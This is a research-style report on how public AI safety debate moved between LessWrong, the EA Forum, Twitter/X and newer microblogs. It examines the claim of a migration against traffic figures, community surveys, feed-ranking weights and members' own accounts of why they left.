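# How AI safety debate moved from forums to Twitter/X and later split across platforms

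## Background: the platforms, the groups and what counts as a move

People who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about them publicly online since the early 2000s. For years, most of that writing appeared on a few blogs and on LessWrong, a forum founded in 2009 by the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. From the late 2010s, much of the quick exchange took place on Twitter, a site for short public posts. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. This report uses "Twitter" for events before the renaming and "X" for those after it. Some researchers then opened accounts on Mastodon, Threads or Bluesky, which work similarly. People often say that the debate left the forums, gathered on Twitter and broke apart when Musk took over. Whether that is accurate depends a good deal on what counts as leaving and on who was talking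 to whom beforehand.

### The groups

AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. Two of the main forums for discussing it are LessWrong and the EA Forum, and many people write on both. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

Machine learning researchers study and build AI systems at universities and companies, and publish at conferences such as NeurIPS. Many have never read LessWrong. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a LessWrong post, is about this gap (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). One commenter on the post guessed that a typical Google engineer would be swayed far more by "your work hurts minorities" than by any argument about runaway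 AI.

AI ethics scholars make a serious version of the charge about minorities. They study harms from AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and they overlap with AI safety less than an outsider might expect. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that divide the fields. Ethics scholars object that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers object that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes an engineer can make to a model. An opinion post on the EA Forum, *The current AI strategic landscape*, describes the gap as closing, with ethics scholars starting to accept safety concerns and safety people taking more interest in social problems.

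Staff of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind form a separate group, although many of them trained as machine learning researchers and some came to the field through LessWrong. Accelerationists are another group. The best known belong to e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, an online movement that favours faster AI development and opposes most AI safety regulation.

These groups are based on job and affiliation, and sorting people by opinion gives different ones. In *AI discourse analyzed*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts, used data on who followed whom to find more, and had an AI model summarise the views in some 400,000 posts from about 740 accounts. They found five camps: people who think good institutions can make AI safe, people who expect it to kill everyone by default, people who want to scale it up fast, advocates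 of open-source models, and sceptics who doubt that current methods lead to AGI. The sceptics' camp also includes critics of present harms, so AI ethics has no camp of its own. Starting from 50 ethics scholars might well have produced different camps.

### A short chronology

- November 2006: Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson begin Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning.
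- February 2009: Yudkowsky uses his posts from that blog to start LessWrong.
- From about 2013: many core members stop posting on LessWrong. Forum users call the people who left "the diaspora".
- 2017: a team under the programmer Oliver Habryka relaunches the site, after a steep decline in 2015 and 2016, as LessWrong 2.0.
- October 2018: the same team launches the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on making AI do what its makers intend.
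- October 2022: Musk completes his purchase of Twitter.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- July 2023: Meta launches Threads, and Musk renames Twitter.
- February 2024: Bluesky drops its invitation requirement and opens to the public.
- November 2024: Bluesky's membership surges after the US presidential election.

The diaspora fits the simple story of a move from forums to Twitter worse than any other entry, because people were leaving Less Wrong some years before Twitter is supposed to have drawn them away, and Twitter was one destination among many. In *History of Less Wrong*, Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues attribute the diaspora to several causes. The community was growing offline in the San Francisco Bay Area, members had other projects, and prominent writers wanted their own blogs, where they could write without asking whether a subject was "within the bounds of Less Wrong".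 Members turned up on Tumblr, Facebook, Twitter and personal blogs, and at local meetups.

The relaunch brought some activity back. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, credits it to the site's first full-time development team, which replaced volunteers. Habryka (2018) announced the opening of the AI Alignment Forum in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. The forum was small by design, with perhaps 50 to 100 members who could post. Its software automatically copied every post and comment to LessWrong, an early case of cross-posting, or publishing the same thing in two places.

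### Forums and microblogs

Twitter, X, Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky are all microblogs. They differ from a forum in ways that affect what sort of argument is possible.

| | Forum (LessWrong, EA Forum) | Microblog (Twitter/X, Bluesky) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Essays of several thousand words are ordinary | A few hundred characters; longer arguments run as chains of posts, though X sells subscribers more room |
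| Threading | Comments nest under one post, on one page | Replies branch, and quoting a post starts a new branch before another audience |
| Voting | Votes up and down, which set a post's place on the page | Likes and reposts, with no public vote against |
| Moderation | A few named moderators who know the subject | Company or server rules, plus each user's power to block |
| Identity | Pseudonyms are common, and a score (karma) records past votes | Real names and pseudonyms mix, and follower counts stand in for reputation |
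| Audience | People who came for the subject | An author's followers, and any strangers the software adds |
| Finding an old argument | Stable links, with tags and search | Hard; a deleted account leaves half a conversation |

People chose the habits in the forum column and sometimes fought over them. *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* explained that the forum's 2018 rebuild replaced a newest-first front page with one that puts top-rated posts higher. *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018) set out rules that allowed pseudonyms but banned using several accounts to repeat one opinion, and it named four moderators. Some votes on the forum count for more than others. In *Revisiting the karma system*, a member complained that a strong vote from an account with fewer than a dozen top-level posts was already worth five points, and that this let a small number of people decide what everyone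 else saw.

Old arguments were also sometimes hard to find. In the discussion under *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, a 2017 post about the relaunch, one user called the old site's search "pretty awful" and noted that it didn't even return results in date order. The developers promised that every old link would keep working, and one of them described this as a requirement for any plan. A shared forum also didn't give writers the control over comments that they had on their own blogs. One prospective contributor in the same discussion wanted to be able to ban commenters who caused fear or defensiveness, as they could on a personal blog, and said they would probably stay away from LessWrong without that power.

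### How people find each other on a microblog

The follow graph is the network of who follows whom. Follows need not be mutual, so a student can follow a famous professor and read her posts without the professor knowing that the student exists. Myers, Sharma and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, analysed the complete graph from late 2012 in *Information Network or Social Network?* (2014). It had 175 million active users and about twenty billion follows. Only 42% of those follows went both ways, and more than 30% of active users had no mutual ties. A follow is therefore weak evidence that two people talk, and a reply is better evidence.

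A ranked feed is a stream of posts in order of predicted user reactions instead of by time. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how X builds its "For You" feed. The software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user doesn't. Models then estimate how likely this particular user is to react to each one, filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes in the advertisements. In the version that Twitter published in 2023, as Li and Gao (2026) set out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, each post's score is a weighted sum:

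score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + further terms

P stands for the predicted probability of each reaction. In an invented example that ignores the other terms, a provocative claim about extinction has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, and scores 0.33. A clear summary of a new paper has chances of 0.2%, 5% and 30%, and scores about 0.23, so the provocative post ranks higher. Weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If nothing else changed, the provocative post would score 0.16 and the summary 0.21, so the summary would rank higher. Both sets of weights count hostile and friendly replies equally.

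A post's place in the feed matters because people react to what is near the top. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, found that a post's position strongly affected how often users liked or reposted it. But outsiders cannot reconstruct exactly what anyone saw on X. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the published code depends on a model, list or setting that the company has not released.

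The network effect is the tendency of a platform to become more valuable to each user as more of the relevant people join. A commenter in the 2017 LessWrong discussion described this without using the term: "Writers go where the readers are and readers go where the writers are." The same commenter thought that a single great writer could sometimes overcome this and start a community alone. The effect also discourages people from leaving a platform. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025), a study of the move from Twitter to Mastodon, concludes that the move remained incomplete partly because users had difficulty taking their connections with them.

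Homophily is the tendency to connect with people like oneself. *Birds of a feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) found it in marriage, friendship, work and advice. It also appears in AI research. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled authors by the keywords in their work. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people with the same label. The labels are rough, since about half of those authors had used both safety and ethics keywords. Writing a paper together is also a much closer tie than arguing on a website, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to Twitter.

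### Leaving, adding and shifting

"Moving" to another platform can mean three things. A departure is closing or abandoning an account. An addition is opening an account on the new platform and keeping the old one. A shift is a change in where somebody posts most. Most of the data is about additions or shifts, although headlines about an exodus suggest departures.

The distinction goes back at least to *Understanding User Migration Patterns in Social Media* (Kumar, Zafarani and Liu, 2011), which separates "site migration", where a person's profile disappears from one site and appears on another, from "attention migration". Attention migration happens when someone who has been active on both sites becomes inactive on one but stays active on the other. The paper defines "active" as taking at least one action within a chosen interval, and it uses a month. Attention migration is therefore stricter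 than a shift, because someone who cuts back from fifty posts a month to one is still active.

Definitions like these affect who is included in a study. In *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon*, Jeong, Sheth and colleagues (2023) followed 10,011 people who, in their words, migrated from Twitter to Mastodon in the ten weeks after Musk's purchase. The team had dropped 266 people whose account on either site was inaccessible by 2 January 2023, a rule that would exclude anyone who had deleted their Twitter account. The sample therefore consisted of people who had added a Mastodon account and kept their Twitter one. More of them turned their attention back to Twitter than towards Mastodon.

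A hypothetical machine learning researcher, Maya, has posted on X for years and opens a Bluesky account in November 2024. In January 2025 she writes 25 posts on Bluesky and four on X, all four in the first week of the month. She keeps her X account and reads X every day. A study that compares lists of accounts would record an addition, because she has accounts on both sites. A study that counts January's posts would record a shift, because most of hers are on Bluesky. A study that looks only at the last two weeks of January and treats silent accounts as abandoned would record a departure. After she announces a paper on X in February, that last method would no longer count her as having left. None of these methods measures her reading, or whether the LessWrong writers she used to argue with on X are on Bluesky.

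### Three claims to test

The simple story makes three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that debate left the forums. LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025, so it did not empty as Twitter filled. A weaker version of the claim is that short exchanges moved while long posts stayed. *Longtermism Twitter*, written by an effective altruist, predicted something like that, with people still publishing long pieces on the EA Forum, Medium or a blog and then sharing them on Twitter. Some of the debate was never on forums or Twitter. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that for years the debate largely took place behind closed doors, between researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Public records of posts miss those conversations.

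The change of owner may also have broken up the Twitter community, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT. Musk took over on 27 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than five weeks later. Millions of newcomers suddenly took up what had been a specialist subject, so any comparison of Twitter before and after the purchase also includes the effect of their arrival.

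The remaining claim is that the exits separated groups that used to argue with each other. This is true only if the groups argued on Twitter, the people who left included those doing the arguing, and the contact did not resume elsewhere. Whether the groups separated may depend largely on a few bridging accounts, which exchange replies or links with two groups otherwise in little contact. In academic publishing, for example, Roytburg and Miller found that removing the 200 best-connected authors from their network raised the share of ties between people with the same label from 83.1% to 89.7%. Testing the claim for Twitter requires records of who replied to whom before and after people left.

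## Traffic and posting records from the forums

LessWrong's steep fall in activity, like the diaspora, came too early for a move to Twitter to explain it. The site recovered during the years when the debate was supposedly moving to Twitter, though activity should have fallen then if the debate was leaving the forums.

### The fall, 2011 to 2017

In 2014 a member charted activity in Discussion, the part of LessWrong for shorter and rougher posts. The number of posts had fallen since 2011, though the trend over the most recent year was less clear, and the total karma readers gave each month had fallen too. Average karma per post had barely changed, so there was no sign that people were writing fewer but better posts. The member guessed that the site simply had fewer visitors. Someone with access to the traffic figures replied that traffic was down only about 15% from its 2012 peak, a much gentler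 decline than the one in posts.

riceissa (2017), in *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, published an overview of the traffic itself, as recorded by Google Analytics, a service that counts visits to websites. LessWrong had 52.2 million pageviews in just under eight years, spread over 19.7 million sessions, or visits. Traffic declined generally from early 2012. It turned up a little in the final weeks, after an effort to revive the site began in late November 2016, but the rise was small next to what the site had lost. The totals are approximate, because Google works from a sample when a site has a lot of sessions.

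Pageviews are a poor measure of debate because they include visitors who arrive from Google, read a post and leave without joining any discussion. The most viewed post of the whole period was "Don't Get Offended", with 681,000 views but a net score of only 32 from members. A commenter pointed out that it ranked high in Google's results for that phrase. "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination" came next, and none of the top twenty is mainly about the dangers of AI. Counts of posts and comments are better evidence, and the LessWrong team published a careful set of them two years later.

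### What came back after the relaunch

LessWrong 2.0 opened to the public in September 2017. To attract people, the team asked Yudkowsky to publish his new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site, where it appeared in late October. In *Data Analysis of LW*, Bloom (2019) examined whether the revived site was attracting new people or relying on its old members. Bloom sorted everyone who posted, commented, voted or viewed in a given month into four groups by how long ago they had first done so, from under 90 days to over two years. Newcomers and veterans were both active, but some kinds of activity had recovered much more than others.

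| Measure | LessWrong 2.0 compared with the old site |
|---|---|
| People posting each month | About 75% of the earlier level |
| New people voting or viewing each month | Higher than at any time on the old site |
| People commenting each month | Nowhere near the earlier level |
| Median length of a post | About 1,000 words, up from about 500 |
| Days a month on which the median user visited | 2 to 3, down from 4 to 5 |
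| New users still returning after three months | About 5%, down from about 20% (a quick estimate, in which Bloom had low confidence) |

These figures cover only logged-in users. Everyone else accounted for more than ten times as many views. The team logged everybody out in March 2018, so readers who didn't log back in dropped out of the count. Some old members opened new accounts at the relaunch and are counted as newcomers. None of these effects seems large enough to explain why voting recovered but commenting didn't.

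The increase in post length is a little misleading. The old site had two sections, Main and Discussion, with median post lengths of about 1,000 and 300 words. Posts on the new site were almost exactly as long as those in Main. Essay writers may therefore have been writing much as before, while the 300-word posts had largely disappeared.

Bloom "vaguely" suspected that the missing comments and the missing short posts were connected. He thought people had used the old LessWrong for some of what they now did on Facebook and other social media, and that the new site met some other need. If so, the forum lost its casual conversation but kept its essays, which supports only a weaker version of the claim that debate left the forum. Bloom didn't test this hypothesis, and it concerns Facebook at least as much as Twitter.

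This explanation fits the fall in visits, since people in the middle of a conversation come back to see the replies, as Bloom noted, while someone who reads one essay a week has no reason to. But other explanations fit too. A LessWrong developer, discussing similar graphs in 2018, thought that comments per post had failed to rise largely because Scott Alexander, a popular essayist whose posts drew enormous numbers of comments, had moved to his own blog. A drop in the number of commenters also leaves those who remain with fewer people to reply to and less to say. The site's figures did show that the average commenter wrote fewer comments a week than before.

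Only one piece of this evidence is specifically about AI. In the same 2018 discussion, a longtime member found it strange that posts on AI alignment were getting so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Far more people now worked on alignment. They may have been discussing it on social media, or just as easily in offices and shared documents.

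### How one could test the social media hypothesis

Monthly totals don't follow individuals, so a steady total could hide a large change in who was using a forum. Bloom found that new arrivals at LessWrong 2.0 roughly balanced the people who didn't return.

A proper test would start with a few hundred people who commented often in, say, 2012. Researchers would find their accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Tumblr and blogs, and count what each person wrote on each site every month. If the hypothesis is right, a person's short comments on LessWrong should fall in the months when their posts elsewhere rise, and people who joined no other site should have kept commenting at about their old rate. If the conversation moved, the same people should also reply to each other on the new site. The hypothesis would be doubtful if people without other accounts reduced their commenting just as fast, or if most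 of those who left stopped posting anywhere. The data would be hard to collect because much of what people write on Facebook is private.

Cross-posting offers an easier test. jefftk's *Commenting Patterns by Platform* counts the replies to one blog's posts on Facebook, Google Plus, LessWrong and Mastodon, the four places where the author had at some point cross-posted everything. If identical posts get more replies on one site than on another, the quality of the writing can't explain the difference. However, the counts cover only one author's circle, and the author's output varied over the years, partly because of small children. They also leave out Twitter, so they can't show whether anyone moved there.

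A test also has to include blogs, because a researcher who compared only LessWrong and Twitter would mistake anyone who had moved to Alexander's comment section for someone who had stopped arguing. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, an essay about the commenters on Alexander's blogs, charts comments per post over the blogs' lifetime and identifies abrupt changes in 2016 and 2021.

### Growth, and the spike of 2023

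LessWrong grew over the next few years. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, reported in its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that activity was four to five times its 2017 level on almost every measure and about twice the old site's peak. Lightcone was asking for money and so had an interest in showing growth, and 2017 was close to the site's lowest point, so the comparison with the old peak is more informative.

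"Almost every measure" may not include comments, the one thing that hadn't recovered by 2019. A LessWrong question, *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, drew an estimate for a typical week in autumn 2024 of about 40,000 logged-out visitors, 4,000 logged-in ones, and 400 people who together wrote 1,000 to 2,000 comments, or roughly 140 to 290 a day. The longtime member who complained in 2018 remembered "hundreds of comments per day" on the old site, so by 2024 commenting may have been back near its old level, though probably not at double it. But the fundraising appeal reports about 100,000 additional comments since 2017, or fewer than 300 a week, so the two figures can't both be counts of all comments.

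Many of the measures peaked in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure attributed the spike largely to the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and his article in *TIME* magazine. Activity was lower in 2024. Lightcone thought the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, had also reduced traffic somewhat, though less than at sites closer to that movement.

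The spike doesn't fit well with the idea that Twitter drew users away from LessWrong. ChatGPT got people arguing about AI on every site at once, so LessWrong and Twitter could both grow for the same reason. This is also a reason for caution about the earlier fall, when LessWrong seemed to shrink as Twitter grew. Suppose LessWrong lost a hundred commenters in 2016 and a hundred new accounts started arguing about AI on Twitter. The totals would be the same whether the commenters had opened those accounts or had taken demanding jobs while machine learning students who had never heard of LessWrong joined Twitter.

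### The busiest year

Traffic rose again in 2025. In December, Lightcone Infrastructure reported 4.2 million users and 22 million pageviews and called it the site's biggest year yet, with nearly twice as many users as in previous years and around 65% more activity. The 52.2 million pageviews up to January 2017 averaged under seven million a year.

Some of those users were AI agents, programs that browse the web on somebody's behalf. In a footnote, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that its traffic figures overstated the increase by about a factor of two, which would leave a rise of roughly a third in activity. The baseline is also uncertain. A year earlier, Lightcone had put annual traffic at around 20 million views and 3 million users, and a rise from there to 22 million views is only 10%. It's hard to know how much traffic would have grown since 2023 without the agents, but these figures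 give no sign that people were abandoning the forum.

Traffic figures also don't measure how much new argument there was. According to one of the site's administrators, most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. Chatbots had also begun sending human readers to the site, between hundreds and thousands a day by Lightcone Infrastructure's estimate.

### Machine-written submissions

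Chatbots were also sending writers to LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure said that the amount of new content submitted to the site more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. LessWrong had adopted its first such policy that year, which barred newcomers from submitting any AI-written text.

Raemon, a moderator, described the typical case in *Raemon's Shortform* as a new user submitting an account of some self-aware process that they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Raemon said 10 to 20 new users did this each day. A colleague counted about eight a day in the latest month, up from fewer than one a day in earlier periods, plus about 80 comments a month. One user wondered why these people all chose LessWrong and spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a piece, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

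How much this inflates the forum's totals depends on whether one counts submissions or published posts. Eight rejected submissions a day is about 240 a month. A user counted 507 accepted posts in the site's public listing for February 2026. If those rates are typical, total submissions would be nearly 50% higher than published posts, even if no other posts were rejected. The tripling in Lightcone Infrastructure's report is therefore weak evidence that people were debating more. Published posts are a safer measure because moderators have removed most of the machine-written ones.

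Even the number of published posts can jump for reasons that have little to do with the state of the debate. In November 2025 Lightcone hosted Inkhaven, a residency at which 41 writers had to publish something every day. They wrote about 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts that month. Without them the total would have been about 536, close to the figure for the following February. The residents' posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, so this was real activity, but a chart of monthly posts would show a single event in Berkeley as a surge in online discussion.

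Traffic data for 2026 are fragmentary. Similarweb (2026), which estimates web traffic from outside, ranked LessWrong 38,129th among the world's websites in January and 33,916th in April. This may mean that its traffic was stable or rising, but a site can also climb the ranking because others fall.

Moderation changed again that year, so the posting record is harder to compare with earlier ones. Raemon reported fewer stories of awakened chatbots and more plausible-looking machine learning experiments, some of which the moderators disagreed about. Under a new policy, LessWrong let authors include AI-written passages in labelled blocks. At the same time, it extended automatic rejection to established users and made the filter stricter. These filter changes alone might explain any later fall in the number of published posts.

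### The EA Forum

*What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (January 2025), by the forum's interim project lead, reports that usage had fallen steadily since early 2023. Usage was still higher than in early 2022, so the forum may have been returning to normal after an unusual burst. The project lead considered this explanation but was still worried.

The FTX scandal was probably part of the reason. It first brought a rush of argument to the forum, and engagement fell as the rush died down. One commenter suggested that the whole movement had changed, because people had been keener to propose new projects when money was plentiful, and critics had felt they had a chance of getting reforms just after the collapse. The project lead thought the staff had made things worse by concentrating on software and neglecting the community. Several commenters blamed the tone, and one said the site read like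 academic papers and wasn't much fun to post on.

Another commenter wondered whether competition from Substack, a blog and newsletter service, had drawn away some of the better writing. The project lead replied that the effect was hard to judge. Some writers copied their newsletters onto the forum, staff did this for a few of them, and some got more response there than on Substack. A third person, who had started a newsletter six months earlier, suspected that Substack might even help the forum, because new writers want readers and will post wherever they can find them. Comparing how often people posted on the forum before and after they started a newsletter could test this, but no one in the discussion had those numbers.

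One comment under *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* sounds much like Bloom's hypothesis about LessWrong. The commenter had come to prefer Slack, Discord "or even Twitter" for live conversation, and used the forum mostly as a searchable store of research. This is only one person's account, and it lists Twitter last.

The decline then stopped. In its *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the site, described usage as "pretty stable" since January. A commenter put engagement at about 240 hours a day. LessWrong's figure from around the same time, 12 million minutes a year, comes to about 550 hours a day, although the two sites may measure engagement differently.

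Usage levelled off while the staff shrank. The forum had the equivalent of about 3.5 full-time staff in January 2025, 2.5 by June according to CEA, and a little over 1.5 in 2026. The manager who left that year had been surprised by how little the team's technical work seemed to affect engagement, even changes that had seemed certain to work. By contrast, the usual account of LessWrong's recovery gives much of the credit to full-time developers. Perhaps developers matter more when a site is close to failing than when it already works. The same manager found that drama drove engagement more than anything else and produced the worst comment sections, so a fall in engagement doesn't always mean worse debate.

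The decline doesn't mean that people were arguing less about AI, because the forum's totals cover every subject, from animal welfare to global health. One analysis of the forum's activity in 2023 found that posts and comments declined over the year, but AI safety became the most frequent topic from March onwards. LessWrong's totals also mix subjects. AI is the largest topic there, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, but the site also hosts posts on obesity, shipping law and game theory. Measuring the AI debate would require sorting posts and comments by subject and counting each year separately.

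Comparing the two forums has also become harder since July 2026, when the EA Forum began running posts through an AI-text detector and labelling them as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. It chose labels over a ban because some writers find AI tools useful and some readers don't mind AI-written posts. If LessWrong's filter rejects an unlabelled AI-written essay, the essay is left out of LessWrong's total of published posts, but it can still count as a post on the EA Forum.

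## Surveys and testimony from forum users

LessWrong's users have asked each other several times where people went when they stopped posting, and why, since counts of posts and visits can't show this. Their answers suggest that Twitter had little to do with the early departures, and that Facebook, Tumblr and one popular blog mattered much more.

### The 2016 diaspora survey

LessWrong members began surveying themselves in 2009. For the 2016 edition, the organiser also recruited on the sites former users had moved to, and called it the LessWrong Diaspora Survey. It had 3,083 respondents, up from 1,503 in the previous survey in 2014. About 1,950 of them answered a question about which communities they were active in, choosing as many as they liked from a list.

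| Community | Active respondents | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 13% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 10% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 8% |
| Effective Altruism Hub | 98 | 5% |
| LessWrong chat room | 76 | 4% |
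| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 3% |
| LessWrong Slack | 55 | 3% |

More respondents were active on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog at the time, than on LessWrong and Tumblr combined. Fewer were active on Twitter than in a text chat room. The survey may understate how many people used Twitter, because someone could follow a dozen AI researchers there without feeling part of "rationalist Twitter" ("rationalist" is what many LessWrong users call themselves). Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a large move from LessWrong to Twitter by 2016.

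Facebook looks more important in a separate question about reading habits, where 325 respondents said they regularly read Yudkowsky's Facebook page and 239 said they regularly read LessWrong.

The organiser took the doubled response as a sign that the community had migrated without shrinking much. This was a natural reading, though the organiser was not neutral, because the survey had started as market research for a website aimed at the same audience. The wider recruitment makes the comparison with 2014 unreliable. For example, if the community had shrunk from 10,000 members to 8,000 while links on other sites raised the share reached by the survey from 15% to 39%, the number of respondents would still have roughly doubled.

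About two thirds of those who answered had never posted on LessWrong, so they had no posting habit to move elsewhere. 215 people had never heard of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. Another 241 had discovered LessWrong through Slate Star Codex, so they had moved toward the forum rather than away from it. The people most likely to have moved to other platforms are those who used to post and had stopped. Of the 642 respondents who had ever posted, 310 hadn't done so for more than a year, but the published totals don't show which sites they were using instead.

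In 2016, about 3,000 people still felt connected enough to LessWrong to fill in a long questionnaire, although 85% of those who answered a question about commenting hadn't commented there all year. Because respondents chose whether to take part, the survey is better for setting a minimum number of such people than for measuring a trend. We can't determine from it whether there had been 3,000 or 10,000 of them two years before.

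Respondents were confused about what it meant to leave LessWrong. When the organiser asked whether they would consider rejoining, 668 said they had never left, nearly twice as many as said they were active on the site. The organiser guessed that they meant the community rather than the website. Meetup attendance explains some of the difference, but about a quarter of the 668 were active neither on the site nor at meetups. Another 762 said they would come back, 205 of them only on certain conditions. According to the organiser, these conditions were overwhelmingly about having something worth reading. This was a problem for LessWrong because the people who might have written that material were among those waiting for it.

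The survey also covered much more than AI. When the organiser asked what a successor to LessWrong should be like, 31% of those who answered wanted less focus on AI and 13% wanted more. Some people who went to Tumblr or Slate Star Codex may have gone partly to discuss other topics.

### Later censuses

The number of respondents has since varied too much to indicate the size of the community. *2022 Survey Results* lists about 300 for 2017, 61 for 2020 and 186 for 2022. It's unlikely that the community shrank by nine tenths between 2016 and 2017, so most of that drop probably reflects how widely the organisers advertised the survey. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week.

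The organiser advertised the 2023 census, which had 558 respondents, in one place at a time and watched how many new responses followed. About three quarters of respondents found the link on LessWrong and a sixth on Discord, a group chat service. Anyone who had moved to Twitter and stopped reading LessWrong was unlikely to see the link.

The organiser of that census did ask about one Twitter community. TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose circle of users, many with some connection to LessWrong. Thirty people, or 6%, said they belonged to TPOT or to Vibecamp, a festival associated with it, and another 39 said "sorta". More people, 34%, said they belonged to the community around Alexander's blogs. The 6% is not directly comparable with the 3% on "rationalist Twitter" in 2016, because the question and the recruitment were different, and some of the 30 may have said yes because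 of the festival.

The censuses also provide little information about AI safety researchers. In 2023 only 82 respondents, about 16%, gave AI as their field of work or study, and many of them may not have worked on safety. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes the demographic data as the organiser's best view of who is using the site and who is in the community. That may be right, but the data shows the community only as seen from LessWrong.

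### Why people said they left

In late 2015 a member called Vaniver published *LessWrong 2.0*, a post about whether to revive LessWrong or close it. (The relaunched site later took the same name as the post.) Vaniver had talked to many of the prominent writers who had left, and those who replied were sorry that the site had faded. Some thought they could prepare new material if everybody came back at once. Vaniver still leaned towards turning the site into an archive and accepting that the community had moved elsewhere.

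One explanation was that LessWrong had already served its purpose, and Vaniver compared it to a booster rocket. Yudkowsky's essays had brought attention and money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), his AI safety organisation, so he could now work on the research instead of building support for it. Other people had presumably read enough about improving their thinking and left to apply it. There was also less left to say about rationality, and writers weren't sure which other subjects belonged on the site. As they wrote less, fewer people visited, which gave the remaining writers even less reason to post.

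Vaniver thought that having his own blog had helped Alexander in particular, because journalists and other outsiders could link to one man's blog without seeming to endorse a whole community, as they would if they linked to LessWrong. Other members no longer needed a website to talk to each other. One said they could go weeks without meeting anybody outside the rationalist world, and could raise an idea at a party or when their roommates came downstairs. Writing an essay meant submitting it to strangers who might decide it was in the wrong section.

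Several people complained about LessWrong's standards but disagreed about the problem. A new user hesitated to thank somebody for a reply, in case the comment wasn't worthy of the site. Another member thought that demands for rigour and fully developed ideas had driven good writers away. A former top-ten contributor, by contrast, said they had left because the quality had fallen, and remembered Yudkowsky objecting to nastiness in the comments. These accounts are partly compatible, since users can pick at small errors in good posts while the site publishes too many bad ones. Somebody else recalled Yudkowsky and other major contributors complaining about that sort of nitpicking. But the accounts lead to different remedies. The former top-ten contributor wanted editors to choose a single post each week, while others wanted a place to chat where nobody voted.

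Facebook avoided some of these problems. One commenter said that people could post anything there, from an odd thought to a long essay, without polishing it or asking friends to review a draft. The replies were kinder, and users could block someone who annoyed them but hadn't broken any rules. None of these advantages depends on one's friends already being there, so the network effect can't fully explain why people used Facebook. But another commenter disliked that search engines couldn't find most discussions there, and that people who refused to use the site for political or privacy reasons couldn't take part. Vaniver worried about an old schoolfriend who kept joining conversations with people from LessWrong.

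The move split the audience as well as the discussion. One small-time regular found it frustrating to follow Yudkowsky, Alexander and others across Facebook, Reddit, Tumblr and personal blogs. Another reader, who had followed only LessWrong's main section and Alexander's posts, had concluded that people had run out of things to say and was surprised to learn that the diaspora had a name. Tumblr discussions were so hard to follow that several people called the site useless for anyone who wasn't already taking part. These users mention Twitter only in passing, usually when listing places where people might be posting.

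Two participants lacked a place to argue about AI specifically. One wanted to discuss how machine learning might apply to "friendly" AI, meaning AI that acts in humanity's interest, with people who roughly shared their outlook, and had found a more technical forum disappointing. The other complained that LessWrong had never been a good place to criticise Yudkowsky's ideas about friendly AI, partly because he discouraged it. If that is right, some of the argument that later took place on Twitter did not move there from LessWrong.

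AI safety researchers had their own reasons for avoiding public comments. In a discussion held after the AI Alignment Forum opened, a researcher with a machine learning approach said that most of the forum's readers held assumptions the researcher did not share. The researcher loosely called these the MIRI viewpoint and estimated that it lay behind all of the forum's last 20 or so posts, excluding newsletters and one retrospective. In an example of homophily, the researcher still talked to people who understood their own view, many of them colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

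The same researcher had moved one public disagreement with another person into private messages, and estimated that the two reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have in long comments. The main reason was that they could reply to each other immediately. They could also skip justifications for anything they already agreed on, which would have made the chat hard for a newcomer to follow. The researcher later posted a summary. Others in the discussion wanted to listen in so they could hear AI safety researchers whose views differed from their own.

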